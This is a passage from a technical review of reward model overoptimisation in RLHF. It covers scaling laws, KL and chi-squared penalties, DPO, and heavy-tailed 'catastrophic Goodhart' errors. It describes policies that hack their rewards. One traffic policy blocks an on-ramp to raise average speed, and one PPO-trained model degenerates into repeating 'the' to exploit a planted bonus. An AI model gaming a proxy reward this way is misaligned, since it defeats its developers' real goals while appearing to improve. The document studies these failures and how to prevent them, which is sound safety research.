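The researchers found these forms by trial and error. The best-of-n law is better supported, because they settled on it using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and it still held when they extended the experiment to $n=60{,}000$. They chose the reinforcement learning law after seeing the whole range, because it extrapolated better than the alternatives. That law has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so they did not expect it to hold near the starting policy.

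Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, explains why the square root is a natural scale. Suppose that under the reference model the reward has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then for any positive number $t$, every policy satisfies

$$\text{gain in reward}\;\le\;\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

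The bound is tightest at $t=\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, or $\sqrt2\,\sigma d$. The gain can therefore grow at most linearly with $d$, whatever the training algorithm. This holds for both the proxy reward and the true reward, provided each has such tails. The bound also rules out an infinite slope at $d=0$, which confirms that the reinforcement learning law fails there.

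Reward model size mattered a good deal. As proxies got larger, $\beta$ fell smoothly in the reinforcement learning runs, while a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though Gao and colleagues could not find an equally clean formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same data four times did not help. Policy size mattered less than they expected, though they tried only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

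Ordinary noise in the proxy would not make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both with bell-shaped distributions. Responses that score $c$ above average on the proxy are then, on average, better than average by

$$c\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any proxy gain is real, and the true reward keeps rising for as long as the proxy does. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, which is also the cause given in the reward claim. The smaller $\beta$ of larger proxies fits this explanation, since a better model should stay accurate further from its training data.

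### A worked example

Take the reinforcement learning law with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, which are illustrative values. The true reward stops rising where the slope is zero:

$$\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad \log d=\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1=1.5\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=4.48$$

At $d=4.48$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, the true reward is $4.48\,(1-0.4\times1.5)=1.79$. It returns to zero where $\log d=\alpha/\beta=2.5$, at $d=12.2$ or about 148 nats. Beyond that point the policy is worse than the model it started from, although its proxy reward may still be rising.

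| $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 7 | 49 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

More than half of the available gain in true reward comes within the first nat of KL divergence from the starting policy. Between 9 and 37 nats, the true reward stays within about 6% of its peak, so a developer who stops somewhat early or late loses little. A developer who never checks the true reward can keep training until all of the gain is lost.

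The best distance is very sensitive to the quality of the reward model. If $\beta$ is 0.3 instead of 0.4, the peak moves from 20 nats to 106 and rises from 1.79 to 3.09. Stopping at 20 nats would then lose about a fifth of the possible gain. No single limit on KL divergence can suit every reward model, even when the policy and training method stay the same.

Gao and colleagues also used the law to estimate how much it would help to refit the reward model during training, as Ziegler and colleagues had done. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same after each refit and that the distances $d$ add up. Under these assumptions, splitting the total distance into $k$ equal stages adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final true reward. In the example, four stages over the same total $d$ of 4.48 would raise the true reward from 1.79 to 4.28. The benefit cannot keep growing with the number of stages,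 because each stage gets shorter (already only 1.12 here) and the law breaks down at short distances. They did not test the predicted gain from refitting.

### The KL penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, but its gold reward there was the same as that of an unpenalised policy at that distance, whereas the argument for KL penalties suggests it should be higher. They concluded that the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the run early. A 2026 experiment with flawed judges, described in a later section, produced the same null result.

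Distance still mattered a great deal in these runs, because the gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its start. The penalty and early stopping worked equally well for ending at a good distance. A penalty has the practical advantage that once the policy settles, it will not drift much further if training goes on too long.

The penalised policies did, however, have a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence. This follows from the formula for the best policy in the previous section, since a policy that solves the penalised problem has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence. An unpenalised run also makes some changes that the reward doesn't favour, and these add to its KL divergence. In this experiment the extra proxy reward came with no extra gold reward, so all of it was due to the proxy's errors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out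 that the higher proxy reward also means the penalty leads to a different policy, which might behave differently on new prompts even if its average gold reward is the same.

Gao and colleagues reported some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, and they mostly used default values for PPO. The experiment also covers only one policy size and one proxy size. They did not test whether the policy kept its old abilities, so the experiment has no bearing on the forgetting claim.

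PPO's update limit also slows the growth of the distance from the starting model. They wrote that this indirect effect seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why. Since the gold reward at a given distance was the same with and without the penalty, they presumably meant the gap between proxy and gold reward, which was larger with it. All the runs used PPO, so the comparison was between an update limit alone and an update limit combined with a KL penalty. The gap may have been smaller without the penalty because of the wasted movement described above, as a policy that exploits the proxy less efficiently will have a smaller gap at the same distance, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

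The update limit slowed the policy's movement away from the starting model but did not stop it. In the runs with no KL penalty, the divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, as in the earlier bell-curve example where every update went in the same direction.

If a penalty is only a way to stop early, developers still need to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see where the gold score peaked, but a developer with real users has no gold score. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a pessimistic stopping rule in simulated environments. The rule always stopped training before the true reward fell, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

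### Why KL divergence is a poor common scale

Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than KL divergence. PPO had the larger gap between proxy and gold reward early on but reached a higher peak gold reward. They concluded that KL divergence is useful for measuring the amount of optimisation within one method but should not be used to compare it across methods.

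This is because KL divergence counts every change in probability, whether or not it affects the reward. If a model has 1,000 equally likely ways of phrasing the same answer and training makes it always use one of them, the divergence is $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, though the answer is no better or worse. If a model answers yes or no to a dangerous request with equal probability and training makes it always answer yes, the divergence is only 0.69 nats. Best-of-n changes the output distribution only by selecting the highest-scoring sample, whereas PPO updates shared weights repeatedly and can accumulate changes that don't affect the reward.

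Some of the distances in the best-of-n law could also be too large. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the usual formula, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, gives only an upper limit on the true divergence. With two equally likely responses, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when every response is so unlikely that the same one rarely appears twice among the $n$ samples. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short ones such as "A sponge" may not.

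### Direct alignment algorithms

Some methods learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It uses the rearranged formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which the reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and $\beta$ is once more the penalty coefficient. Putting this reward into the loss for training a reward model makes the prompt term cancel, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt:

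$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Developers can minimise this loss on a fixed set of comparisons, without sampling from the policy or using PPO. One might hope that this also prevents overoptimisation, since there is no separate scorer to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs in methods such as DPO, which do not train a separate reward model. They trained open Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven values of $\beta$ for each. In place of a gold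 reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to those in the dataset.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With small values of $\beta$, which let the policy move further, the models often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse, so repeated examples cannot be the cause. The smallest model declined soonest, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly declined at all. When Rafailov and colleagues corrected for summary length, the curve changed but the decline remained, so longer summaries do not fully explain it.

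The reinforcement learning law fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The experiments are therefore good evidence for a rise and fall, but poor evidence for the logarithmic term. Neither law can hold at every distance here, because both fall without limit and a win rate cannot go below zero.

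Rafailov and colleagues traced the problem to the comparisons, which leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains one comparison in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's log-ratios for those two responses are equal. A policy that gives each of them a probability of 0.5 satisfies this, and so does one that moves almost all its probability to the third response, which nobody rated. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The loss uses the reference model only on responses in the dataset, so the reference model does little to stop the policy from moving probability to other responses.

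### What later work confirmed and revised

Other groups have reproduced the basic curve with open models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used Pythia models with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among people. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same rise and fall with policies and proxies from the OPT family, averaged over three runs. Both studies used a larger reward model in place of human judges, so they share the original's main limitation, which is that they don't capture the errors people make when they choose responses that only appear to meet their wishes.

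Gao and colleagues found that the true reward depended only on KL divergence when they changed only the strength of the KL penalty. This finding has needed the most revision, because it fails when the reward signal changes. With noisy labels and a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. They then trained five reward models on the same data and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a term for disagreement among the models. With either method, a coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimisation without noticeably lowering the final gold reward.

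Changing the form of the restriction can also help. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties with a method that estimates which responses the reward model's training data cover and keeps the policy among them. This method avoided overoptimisation at larger KL divergences than those where the KL penalty failed. A policy can evidently move far from its start in directions where the reward model is still accurate, but a limit on distance alone does not distinguish these directions from harmful ones.

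*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides a closer comparison, in which the reference model was periodically replaced with the current policy. In theory, if every round converges, $i$ rounds of this lead to the same best policy as keeping the original reference and dividing the penalty coefficient by $i$. In practice, the resets gave better results than either a fixed coefficient or one that shrank on that schedule. The paper attributes this to the penalty after a reset, which holds the policy near a region where the reward model had proved good in the previous round. Leaving more training steps between resets also gave a better gold reward for a given KL divergence. The reward therefore depends on the route a policy takes as well as how far it ends up from the start.

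Policies of different sizes also may not be able to move the same distance safely. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia policies with a reward for variety in place of a KL penalty. At similar KL divergences, the 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimised severely, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion ones did not immediately collapse. By contrast, Gao and colleagues saw nearly equal peaks for their two policies, but they used a different training objective.

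Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up the question of how the amount of comparison data matters, which Gao and colleagues had left without a formula. Their theory treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a bell curve. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses, and it carries no information about any others. If a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the average gain from any policy has two ceilings, one from distance and one from data:

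$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D_{\mathrm{KL}},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Past a divergence of about $\log(pM)$, moving further cannot raise the ceiling. The formula gives developers a reason to allow more distance when they have more data, but the distance it justifies grows slowly. It does not predict the fall in true reward, because it limits the best possible result and does not describe the effect of a flawed proxy.

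Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and one in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to choose between. For the larger proxies, their tests favoured the square root. Under either fit, the peak rises slowly with more data, as 500 times as many comparisons raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. They used best-of-n and reweighted a fixed pool of responses, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

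## When staying close protects the true reward

Theory can partly predict, before training, whether keeping a policy close to its start protects the true reward. The answer depends on how well the proxy works under the starting policy and how extreme the proxy's rare errors are. Below, $U$ is the proxy reward, $V$ is the true reward, and $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$ are the changes in their averages from the starting policy to the trained one.

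### A proxy that works under the starting policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that a designer pictures some typical behaviour and picks a proxy that tracks the goal under that behaviour. In a simulated motorway merge, for example, the goal is a short commute for everyone, and average speed is a reasonable proxy as long as cars behave roughly as human drivers do. Laidlaw and colleagues call the typical behaviour the base policy, which in RLHF is the reference model. They require only that $U$ and $V$ have a positive correlation $\rho$ over the situations and actions that the base policy produces.

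This is a weak requirement, since the two rewards can differ by any amount on behaviour that the base policy never shows. It still excludes scores that are clearly not proxies, such as $-V$. A learned reward model meets the requirement if its errors are small on the base policy's behaviour. If the mean squared error there is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the variance of the true reward, then $\rho\ge1-\varepsilon$.

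The base policy also sets the threshold in their definition of reward hacking, which occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy ends with a lower true reward than the base policy. This is narrower than the usual meaning, because it excludes a policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still above its starting level. The traffic simulator provides a clear example of reward hacking under this definition, where a policy trained on average speed stops its car on the on-ramp, so the motorway flows freely and the cars stuck behind it never arrive.

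### The guarantee

Their main theorem compares the situations and actions that two policies produce over time. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big]$$

For a language model that writes one response to one prompt, this is just the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response. The theorem measures distance between occupancy measures with the chi-squared divergence:

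$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}\right]-1$$

With $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_V$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, every policy that avoids behaviour with zero probability under the base policy satisfies

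$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)$$

The left side is the change in true reward, in standard deviations. The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward on the same scale. The second is the most the proxy's errors could have contributed to that gain. It grows with distance and shrinks to zero as the correlation approaches 1. Suppose $\rho=0.9$, the chi-squared divergence is 1, and the proxy reward has risen by 0.8 standard deviations. The errors can account for at most 0.44 of that, so the true reward must have risen by at least $(0.8-0.44)/0.9$, or 0.40 standard deviations.

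The largest possible guarantee shrinks as the proxy gets worse, despite the factor $1/\rho$. The guarantee is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $(1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2})/\rho$, and that multiplier falls from 0.63 at $\rho=0.9$ to 0.27 at $\rho=0.5$.

The proof starts from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that if a quantity has standard deviation $\sigma$ under the base policy, its average under another policy can differ from its base-policy average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Laidlaw and colleagues rescale both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and subtract $\rho$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. Its variance is $1-\rho^2$, so its average can rise by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. That average equals $\Delta U/\sigma_U-\rho\,\Delta V/\sigma_V$, and rearranging gives the theorem. The argument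 does not assume that the errors are independent of the true reward.

The theorem suggests a training objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\Delta U-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_U\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

The base policy scores zero on this objective, so the best policy scores at least zero and its true reward cannot be lower than the base policy's, though it may be no higher. For every $\rho$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive guarantee.

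For language models, the theorem also stops guaranteeing improvement at fairly small distances from the starting policy. The chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}-1$, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, so at 10 nats it is at least 22,000. With $\rho=0.9$, the proxy reward would then have to rise by 65 standard deviations before the theorem implied any gain in true reward. Mroueh's bound, from the previous section, allows a rise of at most 4.5 standard deviations if the proxy has tails no heavier than a bell curve's. Under that condition, the theorem cannot guarantee a gain for a policy more than about 3.7 nats from its start at $\rho=0.9$, or about 6.5 nats at $\rho=0.99$. Ziegler and colleagues worked at 6 to 10 nats. A policy at those distances may well be better than its start, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

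### Occupancy measures and action probabilities

The usual KL penalty compares the trained policy's action probabilities with the base policy's in each state that the trained policy reaches. In long tasks this can miss large changes. In one of the simulators in *Correlated Proxies*, the policy sets insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

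Small differences in action probabilities accumulate because actions affect later states. Suppose an agent leaves a good state for a bad one with a probability of 1% per step, and training raises this to 2%. The divergence between the action probabilities is only 0.004 nats. In an environment that Laidlaw and colleagues construct, with $\gamma=0.99$, this change raises the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states from a half to two-thirds. They use the construction to prove that, for a broad family of divergences between action probabilities and any way of scaling the penalty, there is an environment in which a policy improves the penalised objective while losing true reward.

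This weakness has little effect on RLHF as most developers practise it. When a policy writes one response to a given prompt, it has no influence on the prompt, so the two kinds of divergence are equal. KL divergence gives the same result even if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. The researchers expect the two kinds of divergence to differ when developers train agents over several turns of conversation or with tools.

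### Experiments in five environments

An occupancy measure has no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the divergence with a second network. This network learns to distinguish the trained policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and its output approximates the log-ratio of the two occupancy measures. The algorithm subtracts a function of that output from the reward and updates the policy with PPO.

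The experiments covered four simulated environments and one language model. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out political costs. In the glucose simulator, the proxy gives more weight to the price of insulin than to the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and a sprinkler makes all of them look watered. The language model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, was trained with RLHF against a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward.

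The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands, and higher is always better. The occupancy columns show the better of two versions, one that compares states and one that compares state-action pairs.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² | Trained on true reward |
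|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action | not run |

Without a penalty, every policy ended with a true reward far below its base policy's. Penalties on action probabilities prevented this, but in the pandemic and glucose simulators they left the policy roughly where it started. Penalties on occupancy allowed real improvement in all four simulators. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less, except in the tomato world, and KL did slightly better in the pandemic simulator. In RLHF, penalizing occupancy has no added benefit over penalizing action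 probabilities, so only the smaller effect, from the choice between KL and chi-squared, remains.

Chi-squared was less sensitive to its coefficient in the RLHF runs. With chi-squared, the policy beat the base policy at every coefficient tested, from 0.0008 to 0.08, while with KL it did so at only two of nine, 0.025 and 0.08. Lower sensitivity matters because the researchers chose the best coefficients by looking at the true reward, which a developer cannot do. When GPT-4o-mini compared the best policies with the base policy, the five chi-squared runs won 52.0% to 54.0% of the time. The five KL runs won 11.9% to 53.8% of the time, and one showed clear reward hacking.

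Part of this contrast may arise because they added sampled estimates of each divergence directly to PPO's loss. If the optimiser treats the sampled responses as fixed, as it normally does with loss terms, their KL estimate has the same average gradient as forward KL, which penalises new and unlikely responses much less than reverse KL does. Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward, as most RLHF does, might have worked better.

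Training results in the simulators also did not always match the theorem. The guarantee holds for any coefficient at or above the recommended $\lambda$, and $\sigma_U$ is always large enough. In the glucose simulator, however, a chi-squared penalty on states and actions with $\lambda=\sigma_U$ gave a median of −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6. An exact solution could not have scored below the base policy, so the cause was presumably an error in the estimated divergence or the optimisation. The same penalty at $0.2\,\sigma_U$ gave the best result in the table.

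### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied when a KL penalty is enough to protect the true reward in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They modeled the proxy as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is an error. Their answer depends on the error's tail, meaning how fast the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks as $t$ grows. The tail is heavy if this probability eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. For example, a bell curve has a light tail, and a distribution whose tail probability falls as $1/t^3$ has a heavy one.

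The favourable case requires light tails and an error that is independent of the true reward. As the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ falls towards zero, the best policy's average true reward then grows without limit, provided that $V$ itself has no upper limit. Independence makes this easy to see. The best policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, which splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. The second factor has no effect on the distribution of $V$, so the policy gains as much true reward as it would with a perfect proxy and the same $\beta$. If $V$ follows a bell curve, the gain is $\sigma_V^2/\beta$, and halving $\beta$ doubles it. (For a best policy to exist at every $\beta$, the tails must fall faster than any exponential, as a bell curve's do.)

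With a heavy tail, a policy can raise the proxy reward by any amount at almost no KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove this by moving probability to rare, very high scores. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability of a score above $t$ under the starting policy, and raise it to $c/t$ while leaving relative probabilities on each side of $t$ unchanged. The average score rises by about $c$ or more, because a share $c/t$ of responses now scores at least $t$. For large $t$, the KL divergence is at most about

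$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

A heavy tail means that $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ eventually falls below $at$ for any positive $a$. The divergence then falls below $ac$, and because $a$ can be as small as we like, the divergence tends to zero as $t$ grows. The next table shows this calculation for a rise of at least 10 in the average score.

| Scores above | New probability | KL, tail $1/t^3$ | KL, tail $e^{-t}$ | KL, standard bell curve |
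|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5 million |

With a light tail, aiming for rarer and higher scores does not reduce the KL divergence required, and with a bell curve it greatly increases it. The result also applies to language models, because a developer could in principle reweight whole responses in this way and calculate the next-token probabilities that produce them.

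If the true reward $V$ has a light tail, its average cannot change much under such a policy, because the KL divergence is close to zero. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward stays at its starting level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's rule that a measure becomes unreliable when it is made a target. It would not quite be reward hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, since the true reward has not fallen.

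The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With an ordinary KL penalty, the researchers think the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow large, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about controllers that hold the divergence near a target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. Under a fixed limit, a policy can increase its proxy reward by making a rare exploit more extreme, which may require less divergence than improving its ordinary responses.

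They demonstrated the failure with PPO by adding an artificial error to the reward. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on a reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared, with a controller targeting a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training the text was still reasonable, but later the proxy reward passed a billion and the responses were mostly "the". Because the researchers designed the error, the experiment shows only that PPO can find such an exploit. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented the failure.

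### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored text with two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve. So did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, but a chat model's responses are the more relevant test.

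Samples of this size reveal little about very rare responses, so the researchers also used an adversarial optimisation method to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence scored only about 2.6 points above an average response, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain 0.026 in reward at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Selecting good ordinary responses would gain far more reward at the same divergence. A stronger search might still find a more damaging sequence, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too.

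If reward models have light-tailed errors, the favourable theorem seems to imply that there should be no overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues measured it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of the true reward. Responses that a reward model greatly overrates may tend to be bad, like the fridge summary quoted earlier.

Weaker substitutes for independence are not enough. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, $V$ follows a standard bell curve. The error is zero when $V$ is outside the range −1 to 1 and otherwise follows a wider bell curve centred on zero. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, and the errors have light tails. But a response with a very high proxy score is almost certainly a mediocre one with a large error, because excellent responses are far rarer. They state that the average true reward of the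 selected responses tends to 0 as the required score rises, but a direct calculation gives 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre responses. With either limit, the true reward stops growing while the proxy reward continues to rise.

### A rare exploit under both divergences

One example connects the two lines of theory. Suppose that the proxy is exactly right on ordinary responses, whose rewards have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reference model also has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an exploit, with a proxy reward of 1,000 and a true reward of 0. Training produces a policy that uses the exploit 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The expected proxy reward rises by about $0.01\times1{,}000=10$, and the true reward does not change. The two divergences are

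$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999}=0.092-0.010=0.082$$

$$\chi^2=\frac{0.01^2}{0.000001}+\frac{0.99^2}{0.999999}-1\approx100$$

KL divergence multiplies the exploit's new probability by the logarithm of its 10,000-fold increase, which is only 9.2, while chi-squared divergence multiplies it by the full 10,000. A KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$ would subtract only 0.008 from this policy's objective, while the exploit adds 10. The penalty would outweigh that gain at this rate of use only if $\beta$ exceeded about 120. A penalty that strong would also stop nearly all useful learning, because the best policy would improve its ordinary responses by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

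If the exploit is rarer and more extreme, with a probability of one in a trillion and a reward of a million, and the policy uses it once in 100,000 responses, the gain is again 10. But the KL divergence falls to 0.00015 nats, which makes this a small example of the heavy-tail failure. The chi-squared divergence is still 100. In general, it cannot shrink to zero while the proxy reward gains a fixed amount, because the gain is at most $\sigma_U\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This protection requires the proxy to have finite variance, so it does not cover tails as heavy as $1/t^2$.

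The theorem in *Correlated Proxies* gives a tight bound here. The exploit adds 1 to the proxy's variance, so $\sigma_U=\sqrt2$ and $\rho=1/\sqrt2$, and the recommended $\lambda$ is 1. The penalty is $\sqrt{100}=10$, which cancels the gain. The theorem therefore guarantees a change in true reward of at least zero, and the actual change is zero.

The same calculation shows that the penalty can also offset real improvement. A policy that improved its ordinary responses by one standard deviation, without using the exploit more often, would have a chi-squared divergence of at least 1. Its penalty would be at least as large as its gain, so the theorem would not guarantee any improvement, even though the entire gain was real.

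A developer would also struggle to set $\lambda$. The natural way to estimate the correlation is to have people score a sample of the reference model's responses. With a sample of 10,000, the exploit has a 99% chance of not appearing. The measured correlation would then be 1 and the recommended $\lambda$ would be 0, which means no penalty. The guarantee depends on the true correlation, which can be strongly affected by a response too rare to appear in the sample.

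A small KL divergence protects the true reward to some extent, as long as rare disasters do not dominate that reward. If the exploit had a true reward of −1,000 instead of 0, the policy would lose 10 in true reward at the same KL divergence of 0.082 nats.

### A chi-squared penalty for language models

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrived at chi-squared divergence by asking what a fixed set of human comparisons can teach. They assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the comparisons. The accuracy that a reward model loses on another policy's responses then depends on that policy's coverage:

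$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives one time in a million, its coverage value is a million, and the response appears on average about once in a million samples from the reference policy. A low value therefore means that the data cover the policy well.

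Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, χPO uses $z+\log z$. This corresponds to a penalty on both the chi-squared and the KL divergence. Huang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies the following for any chosen comparison policy $\pi^*$, given a suitable coefficient:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;K\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}}{n}}$$

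Here $J$ is the expected true reward, $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $K$ collects the remaining terms. The learned policy is nearly as good as any policy the data cover well. Known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, so one poorly covered exploit can make them useless. The researchers conclude that overoptimisation comes partly from using the available comparisons poorly, not just from having too few.

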